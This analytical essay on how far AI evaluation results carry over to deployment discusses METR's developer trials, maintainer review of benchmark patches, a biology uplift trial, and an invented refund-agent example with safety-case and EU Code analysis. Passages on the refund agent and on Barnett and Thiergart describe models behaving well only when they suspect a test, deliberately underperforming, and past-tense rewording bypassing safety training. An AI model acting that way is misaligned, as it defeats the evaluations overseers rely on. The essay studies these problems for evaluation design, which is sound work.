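| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
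| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made giving up AI for half the tasks less attractive.

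Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time needed by 5% on 80 of them and by 60% on the other 20, an average saving of 16%. If she keeps those 20 out of the trial because she dreads doing them without AI, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks she submits.

METR therefore thinks its later estimates are probably too low, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, and would mean that newer tools had reversed the original result. But the trial doesn't show how large the gain is. METR also notes that some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

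Outcomes other than time also matter. Developers in the later trial reported that AI changed which tasks they attempted and how well they did them. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much time they saved. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour. Building it by hand would have taken days, but without AI she might never have bothered, so the large time saving may have added little value. However, the survey relies on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be very wrong.

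### Whether anyone would accept the code

SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to decide whether a patch (a proposed change to the code) solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch and decides whether to merge it into the official version. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects review 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

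Maintainers can disagree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. METR measured this by mixing in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others did not really solve the problem or broke other parts of the software.

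The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score in the example between 42% and 62%. The conclusion that tests and maintainers disagree doesn't depend on the adjustment, since the unadjusted gap was larger, at 35 points.

METR doesn't claim the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. A better prompt might also have fixed many of the problems with style. The study shows that a test score of 60% does not mean a model would resolve 60% of a project's problems if someone submitted its patches unrevised. It would take a different experiment to measure how much more the model could resolve after a round of comments, and how much of the maintainers'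 time this would take.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Successive Claude models improved. Claude Opus 4 produced more patches whose only fault was poor code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. But on average, maintainers' acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, so newer models may not have closed the gap between the two. METR treats this trend as weak evidence because it is smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis includes only models that were the best of their time.

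### The external validity of the trials

A randomised trial measures effects on people, but it tests only particular people doing particular tasks with particular models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to state which users, tasks, settings and AI systems their results are meant to cover, and what further evidence would be needed to apply them more widely. It recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of these, not about the effects of AI in general.

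The Oxford participants read about symptoms that a doctor had chosen instead of having symptoms of their own, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Someone in pain knows more about their symptoms than a short description contains and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions, but may be too frightened to think clearly. So it isn't obvious whether a chatbot would help real patients more or less than it helped these participants.

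The biology trial was easier than a real attempt to make a virus in some ways and harder in others. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which helped participants more than starting from nothing would have. But participants could work only during the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, and someone determined to succeed might continue for longer than eight weeks. These differences affect how many people finish, but it is harder to predict how they affect the amount a model helps. A model could be more useful to someone who also has to find suppliers and set up equipment, or that person could fail for reasons that no model can fix.

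Researchers could use the transport formula if they knew how much a model helps each type of person. Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit in the cell culture task differed by reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models, and found no differences. With about 77 people in each group, though, they could easily have missed moderate differences. People who used the models more were also no more successful, but this is weak evidence that usage doesn't matter, because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

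New models come out faster than trials can finish. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version during a study so that everyone receives the same treatment. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants each new model as it came out, including GPT-5 in August 2025, more than halfway through the study. This is closer to real use, but their result describes a mixture of models that future users won't have in the same proportions.

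The choice of control group affects what a developer can learn from a trial. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool for their control group, including the summaries that search engines show above their results. This was the right comparison for measuring what language models add to internet access. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much it adds for people who can already use the previous one. That effect could be much smaller, or larger if the new model can do something that older ones could not.

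The guidelines also set a stricter threshold for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The medical students' result meets it. METR's original slowdown does not, since its confidence interval begins just above zero, and neither does the improvement in cell culture, even among participants who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). A strict threshold reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, and in research on dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be worse than a false positive. The guidelines' advice to report the size of an effect with its confidence interval is more useful there. For example, the biology trial's interval shows readers that the trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase and therefore did not prove safety.

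Some of these problems get worse as people come to rely on AI. The guidelines warn about participants who do not follow their assigned condition, and one developer in METR's trial completed none of the tasks he was supposed to do without AI. METR is considering several new designs. One would give everyone the same fixed tasks. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but the tasks would no longer come from their own work. Another would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would also stop them from choosing tasks to suit the trial, but even more of the people who depend on AI would probably refuse to take part.

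## Whether every inference to deployment needs an equivalence argument

Randomised trials measure what happens when people use a model, but applying the results to other people, tasks and models requires a further inference. A simple invented product makes it easier to see whether that inference always needs its own argument.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refund requests. The shop's rules forbid refunding an order that doesn't exist or paying back more than the customer spent. Before launch, testers play customers in 2,000 staged requests, and the agent never breaks these rules. The shop would like to conclude that the agent will also follow them with real customers.

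### The case for the thesis

On one view, the shop can't reach this conclusion from the test result alone. It also needs an equivalence argument, a separate case that test and deployment are alike in whatever the conclusion depends on. The reasoning has three premises:

1. A test result reports what a system did under one treatment, which includes the instructions, tools, requests and scoring that the testers chose.
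2. Deployment is a different treatment.
3. What a system did under one treatment is evidence about another only if the two are alike in whatever the outcome depends on.

If these claims are true, a test result supports a claim about deployment only when combined with the premise that the test and deployment are alike in the ways that matter.

Few people would dispute that deployment is a different treatment, since even if the shop tested an exact copy of its live system, the testers would not be customers. The premise about likeness is more contentious. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains the problem behind it with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the rule that all emeralds are green. It also fits the rule that all emeralds are "grue", which means green if first examined before a certain future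 date and blue otherwise. The two rules predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date, so the observations so far can't show which rule to extend.

The shop's 2,000 clean requests are equally consistent with an agent that always obeys the refund policy, one that obeys it only when customers give up after one refusal, and one that obeys it only when it suspects a test. More staged requests of the same kind would not help distinguish these possibilities. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) similarly argues that if a model can follow one policy in safety tests and another in deployment, the same record of good behaviour is compatible with several policies that differ sharply outside the test. As a practical example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones.

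Taken strictly, though, the premise about likeness is false. A test can differ from deployment in an important way and still be informative if the testers know whether the difference raises or lowers the result. If the shop hires experienced fraudsters and gives each an hour with the agent, they will probably succeed more often than ordinary customers, and this difference makes a low success rate reassuring. The transport formula similarly corrects for a known difference in the mix of requests. A more defensible thesis is that the shop needs a reason to think test and deployment are alike in what matters, or differ only in ways whose effect it can calculate or limit.

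### The thesis applied to four claims

Capability claims are the hardest case for the thesis. If one tester had obtained a forbidden refund and could do it again, this would show that the agent can commit a breach, however unlike a customer the tester was. Mook's artificial experiments can similarly show that something is possible. Kaur (2026) quantifies this kind of evidence in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab. If a test has a 1% chance of reporting a reproducible failure in a system that can't produce one, such a report multiplies the odds that the system can produce the failure by up to 100. A test that finds no failure barely changes those odds when failures are rare.

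Even here, the inference to deployment needs a small premise, that the deployed system has everything the breach required. The breach shows what the tested agent can do, but the shop wants to know about the agent it will deploy. If the live payment software would have blocked the refund, the tested agent had an ability that the deployed one lacks. Without the premise, the breach supports a claim only about the tested system. The premise is usually easy to check.

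A circumstance claim might be that the agent refuses a refund whenever a customer has no order number. The test supports this for the requests the testers wrote, but other customers without an order number could word their requests very differently. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, AISI's research on sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) found that phrasing alone substantially changes how models behave. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense has also been enough to bypass some models' safety training.

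How much testers have to argue therefore depends on how they word the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of a token limit. A low limit makes a benchmark score wrong if the score is supposed to measure everything a model can do. But a score that describes only the model with a particular scaffold and budget can be accurate, and the limit is a problem only when someone applies the score to a system with a larger budget.

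The shop probably cares most about a rate claim, such as that fewer than one request in 10,000 will end in a breach. This claim needs an equivalence argument even under the conditions set out in *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The paper allows a measurement to support a claim about the thing it measured if it covers the relevant cases and nobody expects the setting to differ. Expecting no difference is the equivalence premise, and the shop needs a reason to expect it.

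Consequence claims need the most support, because they depend on several steps. The shop might have one study in which the agent follows the rules in staged chats, and another in which its accountants catch 90% of wrongful refunds made by human clerks. It can't simply combine the two, because the accountants may know what a clerk's mistakes look like and miss the agent's. Reynolds calls this a failure of composition, in which two inferences are each sound but don't support a conclusion together. He cites companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of the tools' design. A later evaluation found hallucinations in response to more than 17% of queries.

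The thesis therefore holds for all four kinds of claim, but requires much less for some than for others. This fits the principle in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that more general inferences need stronger conditions and more evidence.

### Could something else do the same job?

The shop could avoid much of the equivalence argument by sampling. If it drew 2,000 of last month's customer requests at random, the sample would tend to match that month's traffic even in respects nobody had thought of. This is a serious objection to the idea that testers must defend each similarity between the test and deployment separately, because they can defend the sampling procedure instead.

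But the shop wants to know about next month, when the requests may be different. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of image classifiers, which became less accurate when researchers tested them on newly collected pictures instead of the standard ImageNet collection. The shop's customers will also be responding to the new agent, whereas last month's were responding to somebody else. Sampling reduces the equivalence argument to a few assumptions, mostly about change over time, and people who want to cheat the shop have a reason to make them false.

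A record of accurate forecasts might make resemblance unnecessary. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra, people can use them for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is. Psychologists call this criterion validity. Likewise, the shop could rely on its staged tests if they had correctly predicted earlier agents' breach rates, even if the tests looked nothing like real requests.

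A record of correct forecasts would be an alternative to comparing the test with deployment feature by feature, but the next agent still has to resemble the earlier ones in whatever ways made the forecasts accurate. Even if it does, 20 correct forecasts in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The record could also be good because the outcomes were easy to predict. Chan suggests comparing a developer's forecasts with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. A developer who can't beat them probably doesn't understand how the model's behaviour generalises.

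Developers may not have time to build such a record for dangerous models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn that developers might train only a few more generations of models before one becomes dangerous, and that a new algorithm could make previously reliable forecasts wrong. OpenAI has since begun such a record for chatbots by forecasting from real conversations, but its forecasts cover ordinary misbehaviour and include some large errors.

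Knowing how a system works can be better than either a sample or a record. Suppose the shop's payment software rejects any refund without a matching order. The shop can then conclude, without testing the agent, that it will never refund an order that doesn't exist, whatever customers type. The shop doesn't have to compare testers with customers, because it knows the difference can't affect the outcome.

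This is still an equivalence argument, though the most attractive kind. It identifies the payment software as the only thing the outcome depends on and assumes that the deployed copy works like the one the shop examined. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to give away money, such as issuing vouchers. Nobody has a comparably complete account of what determines a language model's output. Steel's method of comparing mechanisms only where they are likely to differ would reduce what the shop needs to know, but the shop would still need to know where differences are likely.

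When developers test a model on a proxy task, a safer stand-in for a dangerous one, they rely on a theory of how the two tasks are related. Barnett and Thiergart explain that failing the proxy shows inability to do the dangerous task only if that task requires being able to do the proxy. If a model could reach the same goal another way, its failure would be poor evidence of safety.

Reiss would tell the shop to start from the claim about real customers and ask what evidence that claim needs. The shop might then give the agent 1% of real requests for a month and have staff check every refund. This is good advice for a shop, and after such a trial the staged test would matter much less. But it doesn't refute the thesis, because the shop would then be extending the trial's results, instead of the staged test's, to the other 99% of requests and to later months, when staff may not check every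 refund. That step also needs support, though less. A developer can't safely run a similar trial to find out whether a model will help someone release a virus.

One might also object that the thesis is trivial. Every inference from observed to unobserved cases assumes some likeness between them, so a critic could use the thesis to reject any test. Reynolds accepts that he has no general solution to the problem of induction, and says that stating the assumption only opens a particular inference to inspection. Background knowledge about which differences are likely to matter keeps the demand reasonable. A critic gives the shop reason to worry by pointing out that real customers can keep the money, but not by pointing out that the test used a different font from the live website.

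When nobody knows whether a difference between evaluation and deployment matters, the need for an equivalence argument should depend on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend adjusting the standard of evidence to the potential harm. A shop can launch a model, watch its own accounts and correct mistakes. If a model might help someone build a weapon, an unexamined difference is a reason to delay release.

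### What the argument has to cover

Reynolds says that when one finding is used to support another, the two must match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or a separate argument must connect them where they differ. Incentives are a useful addition to this list for tests of AI agents, because customers and models may both behave differently when something is at stake.

| Element | What the shop has to show | Possible evidence |
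|---|---|---|
| System | Customers will get the same model, instructions, tools and permissions | A comparison of the tested and live configurations |
| Inputs | The staged requests cover what customers will ask, in realistic proportions | A random sample of real requests |
| Setting | The payment software, interruptions and supervision are similar | A test on a copy of the live system |
| Incentives | Real money doesn't change how hard people try, and the agent doesn't behave better because it suspects a test | Paid attackers; checks for evaluation awareness |
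| Time | The result will hold after customers, policies and the model change | Repeated tests and monitoring |
| Outcome | The scoring finds the breaches that the shop cares about | Staff checks on a sample of scored requests |

The claim determines which elements need the most attention. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, whether the test measured that thing, and whether the inference relies on an abstract property such as reasoning. They apply these questions to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

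To claim that a system can answer questions like those in GPQA, an evaluator mainly has to show that GPQA covers the subjects well and that the result holds for other question formats and settings. To claim that the system can answer scientific questions in general, the evaluator should also show that GPQA scores predict success on other measures, such as real graduate exams. A claim about general reasoning needs evidence that GPQA measures reasoning rather than memory, such as a comparison of its scores with those on other tests of reasoning and of memory.

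To infer from GPQA scores how well a model makes medical diagnoses, an evaluator without direct evidence that the scores predict this has to argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning is related to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Salaudeen and colleagues note that researchers rarely have the theory needed to connect such abilities in AI systems. The results of the Oxford trial described earlier suggest that the argument also needs a step from the model's diagnosis to the patient's decision.

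Their framework also covers the effects of using a test. An employer who mistakes a high GPQA score for broad competence might replace workers with a system that can't do their jobs, even if the score is accurate.

The framework shows which evidence is missing, but its ratings ("reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient") don't measure how wrong a conclusion might be. Standard criteria can also be a poor fit for a particular claim. In the version that Uuk and colleagues used, a study earns a good rating for external validity partly by testing several families or sizes of model. That makes sense for a claim about AI models in general, but the shop plans to use only one agent and would learn little about it from tests of five others.

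### Safety cases

Developers can set out an equivalence argument as part of a safety case, like the earlier one for safeguards against misuse. In a safety case for the refund agent, the main claim might be that losses from breaches will stay below a certain amount. Supporting claims would cover how often breaches occur, how much each costs and how quickly staff notice, each with its own evidence.

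Kaur names three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The test has to be large enough to detect a relevant difference, its inputs have to represent those in deployment, and the system has to pass because of a general property rather than because it learned to pass the test. Adding more staged requests helps only with the first condition. A safety case also has to combine evidence from different sources, and Reynolds warns that sources can be less independent than they look. If two AI graders come from the same family of models, they may miss the same breaches, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

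Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list assumptions behind safety cases that rely on evaluations. For existing models, evaluators assume that they have thought of every relevant way a model could cause harm, that their proxy tasks are good measures of the dangerous ones, and that they have brought out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Evaluators can consult experts on what criminals would try, and they can fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, whereas the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because it might find a method that no person has considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

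They find more assumptions behind forecasts about future models. For example, developers expect a model to show an early warning sign, such as a weaker version of a dangerous ability, well before it acquires the full ability. But the two could appear together, and nobody has a method for predicting how far apart they will be.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with review by outside experts. They write that if the assumptions are unjustified, it is inappropriate to draw conclusions about a model's capabilities "beyond the specific tests". This is close to the thesis and would be a useful rule for a system card. They also say that regulation based on evaluations should halt development when the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, this second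 rule could stop work on the most advanced models. Whether that is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe one thinks the harm is. Someone who thinks the danger is small could still accept the requirement to publish the assumptions.

Listing the assumptions also shows how quickly small doubts add up. If a safety case needs all six elements in the table to hold, and each has an independent 95% chance of holding, there is only a 74% chance that they all do. The other 26% is the chance that the argument has a gap, which is not the same as the chance of harm, because the agent may behave well anyway.

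### What the EU Code requires

Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed four standards for evaluations under the EU's AI Act: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code applies the first three to the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories must also run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, but these don't have to meet the same standards.

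Several of the chapter's other requirements cover parts of an equivalence argument. Before release, a signatory must give the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If the refund agent were a model of this kind, those conditions might include access to a new payment tool. The signatory also needs a safety margin that accounts for factors such as incomplete elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

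Signatories must update their report if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because people use the model in a materially different way or because something has undermined the external validity of the tests. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules account for changes after release better than a single test before release could. But nothing in the chapter, including the rule on documenting differences between test and deployment, explicitly requires a signatory to show that each known difference is harmless.

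The chapter contains one explicit equivalence argument, between two models. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through a full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, score higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), or have any known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The signatory can then skip some obligations, such as hiring independent evaluators. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

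This makes sense for risks that depend mainly on ability. If a model can't help anyone build a weapon, a less able version with the same safeguards probably can't either. It is less convincing for propensities, because a smaller model may be easier to confuse or more likely to break a rule. The benchmarks in this test also measure only capabilities. The condition about propensities covers only known and reasonably foreseeable differences, so a signatory that has tested a model less may meet it more easily. The chapter partly addresses this by requiring a wider safety margin when information is lacking.

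METR's (2025) template for developers' safety frameworks draws on the Code and includes its standards for validity and reproducibility, along with safety margins. A developer that adopted the template would still have to decide what counts as enough evidence. Developers do report how they elicit capabilities. For example, the Future of Life Institute records cyber tests with flexible token limits and weapons-related tests that a model passes if it succeeds in any of five attempts. These details help to show that testers had resources similar to an attacker's, but that is only one part of an equivalence argument.

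### No breaches in 2,000 requests

The refund agent shows how much each missing part can matter. Suppose first that the likeness is perfect: the 2,000 staged requests are an independent random sample of what the deployed agent will receive, and it behaves identically. At a breach rate of p, the test has a probability of (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ of finding no breaches. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.15%, so that is the 95% upper limit. Even under these ideal conditions, the shop can't rule out 1,500 breaches per million requests.

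Kaur's method shows how little the clean result reveals about rare breaches. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the breach rate is 1,000 per million or 500. The result multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 2.7. If the choice is between 100 and 50 per million, it multiplies them by only 1.1. In the second case, a single breach would have multiplied the odds in favor of the higher rate by about 1.8. To bring the upper limit down to 100 per million, the shop would need about 30,000 clean requests.

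The next table removes the similarities between the evaluation and the deployment one at a time. For any untested part of the deployment, the calculation assumes that every request ends in a breach.

| Likeness the shop can't show | Supposition | Upper limit per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test and deployment match perfectly | 1,500 |
| System | At busy times, 10% of requests go to a cheaper, untested model | 101,000 |
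| Inputs | 1% of customers make a kind of request that the testers never tried | 11,500 |
| Inputs | The test used 100 stories in 20 wordings each, and wording never affects the outcome | 29,500 |
| Setting | The live payment software times out in 2% of requests, which never happened in the test | 21,500 |
| Incentives | The agent recognised 80% of the staged requests and behaved well for that reason | 7,500 |
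| Outcome | The scoring misses half of all breaches | 3,000 |
| Time | Customers discover a trick and share it online | No limit from this test |

The true rates are probably far below most of these limits. For example, it is unlikely that every customer whose payment timed out would receive a forbidden refund. The shop knows this from experience with payment software, or could learn it from a few dozen staged timeouts, but it can't infer it from the 2,000 requests.

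The shop can also use the table to decide what to test next. If 1% of customers make an untested kind of request, testing another 28,000 requests of the kinds already tested would lower the limit only from 11,500 to about 10,100, while 300 clean requests of the untested kind would lower it to no more than about 1,600. If the payment software rejects every refund that breaks the rules, no forbidden refund can go through it under any of the table's suppositions.

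Whether the shop should close every gap depends on how much harm a breach does. If each breach costs £20, 1,500 breaches per million requests would cost £30,000, which might be less than the shop saves on staff. A hospital with the same test result for an agent that approves prescriptions would need a much lower limit on the breach rate and much better evidence that its patients resemble those in the test.
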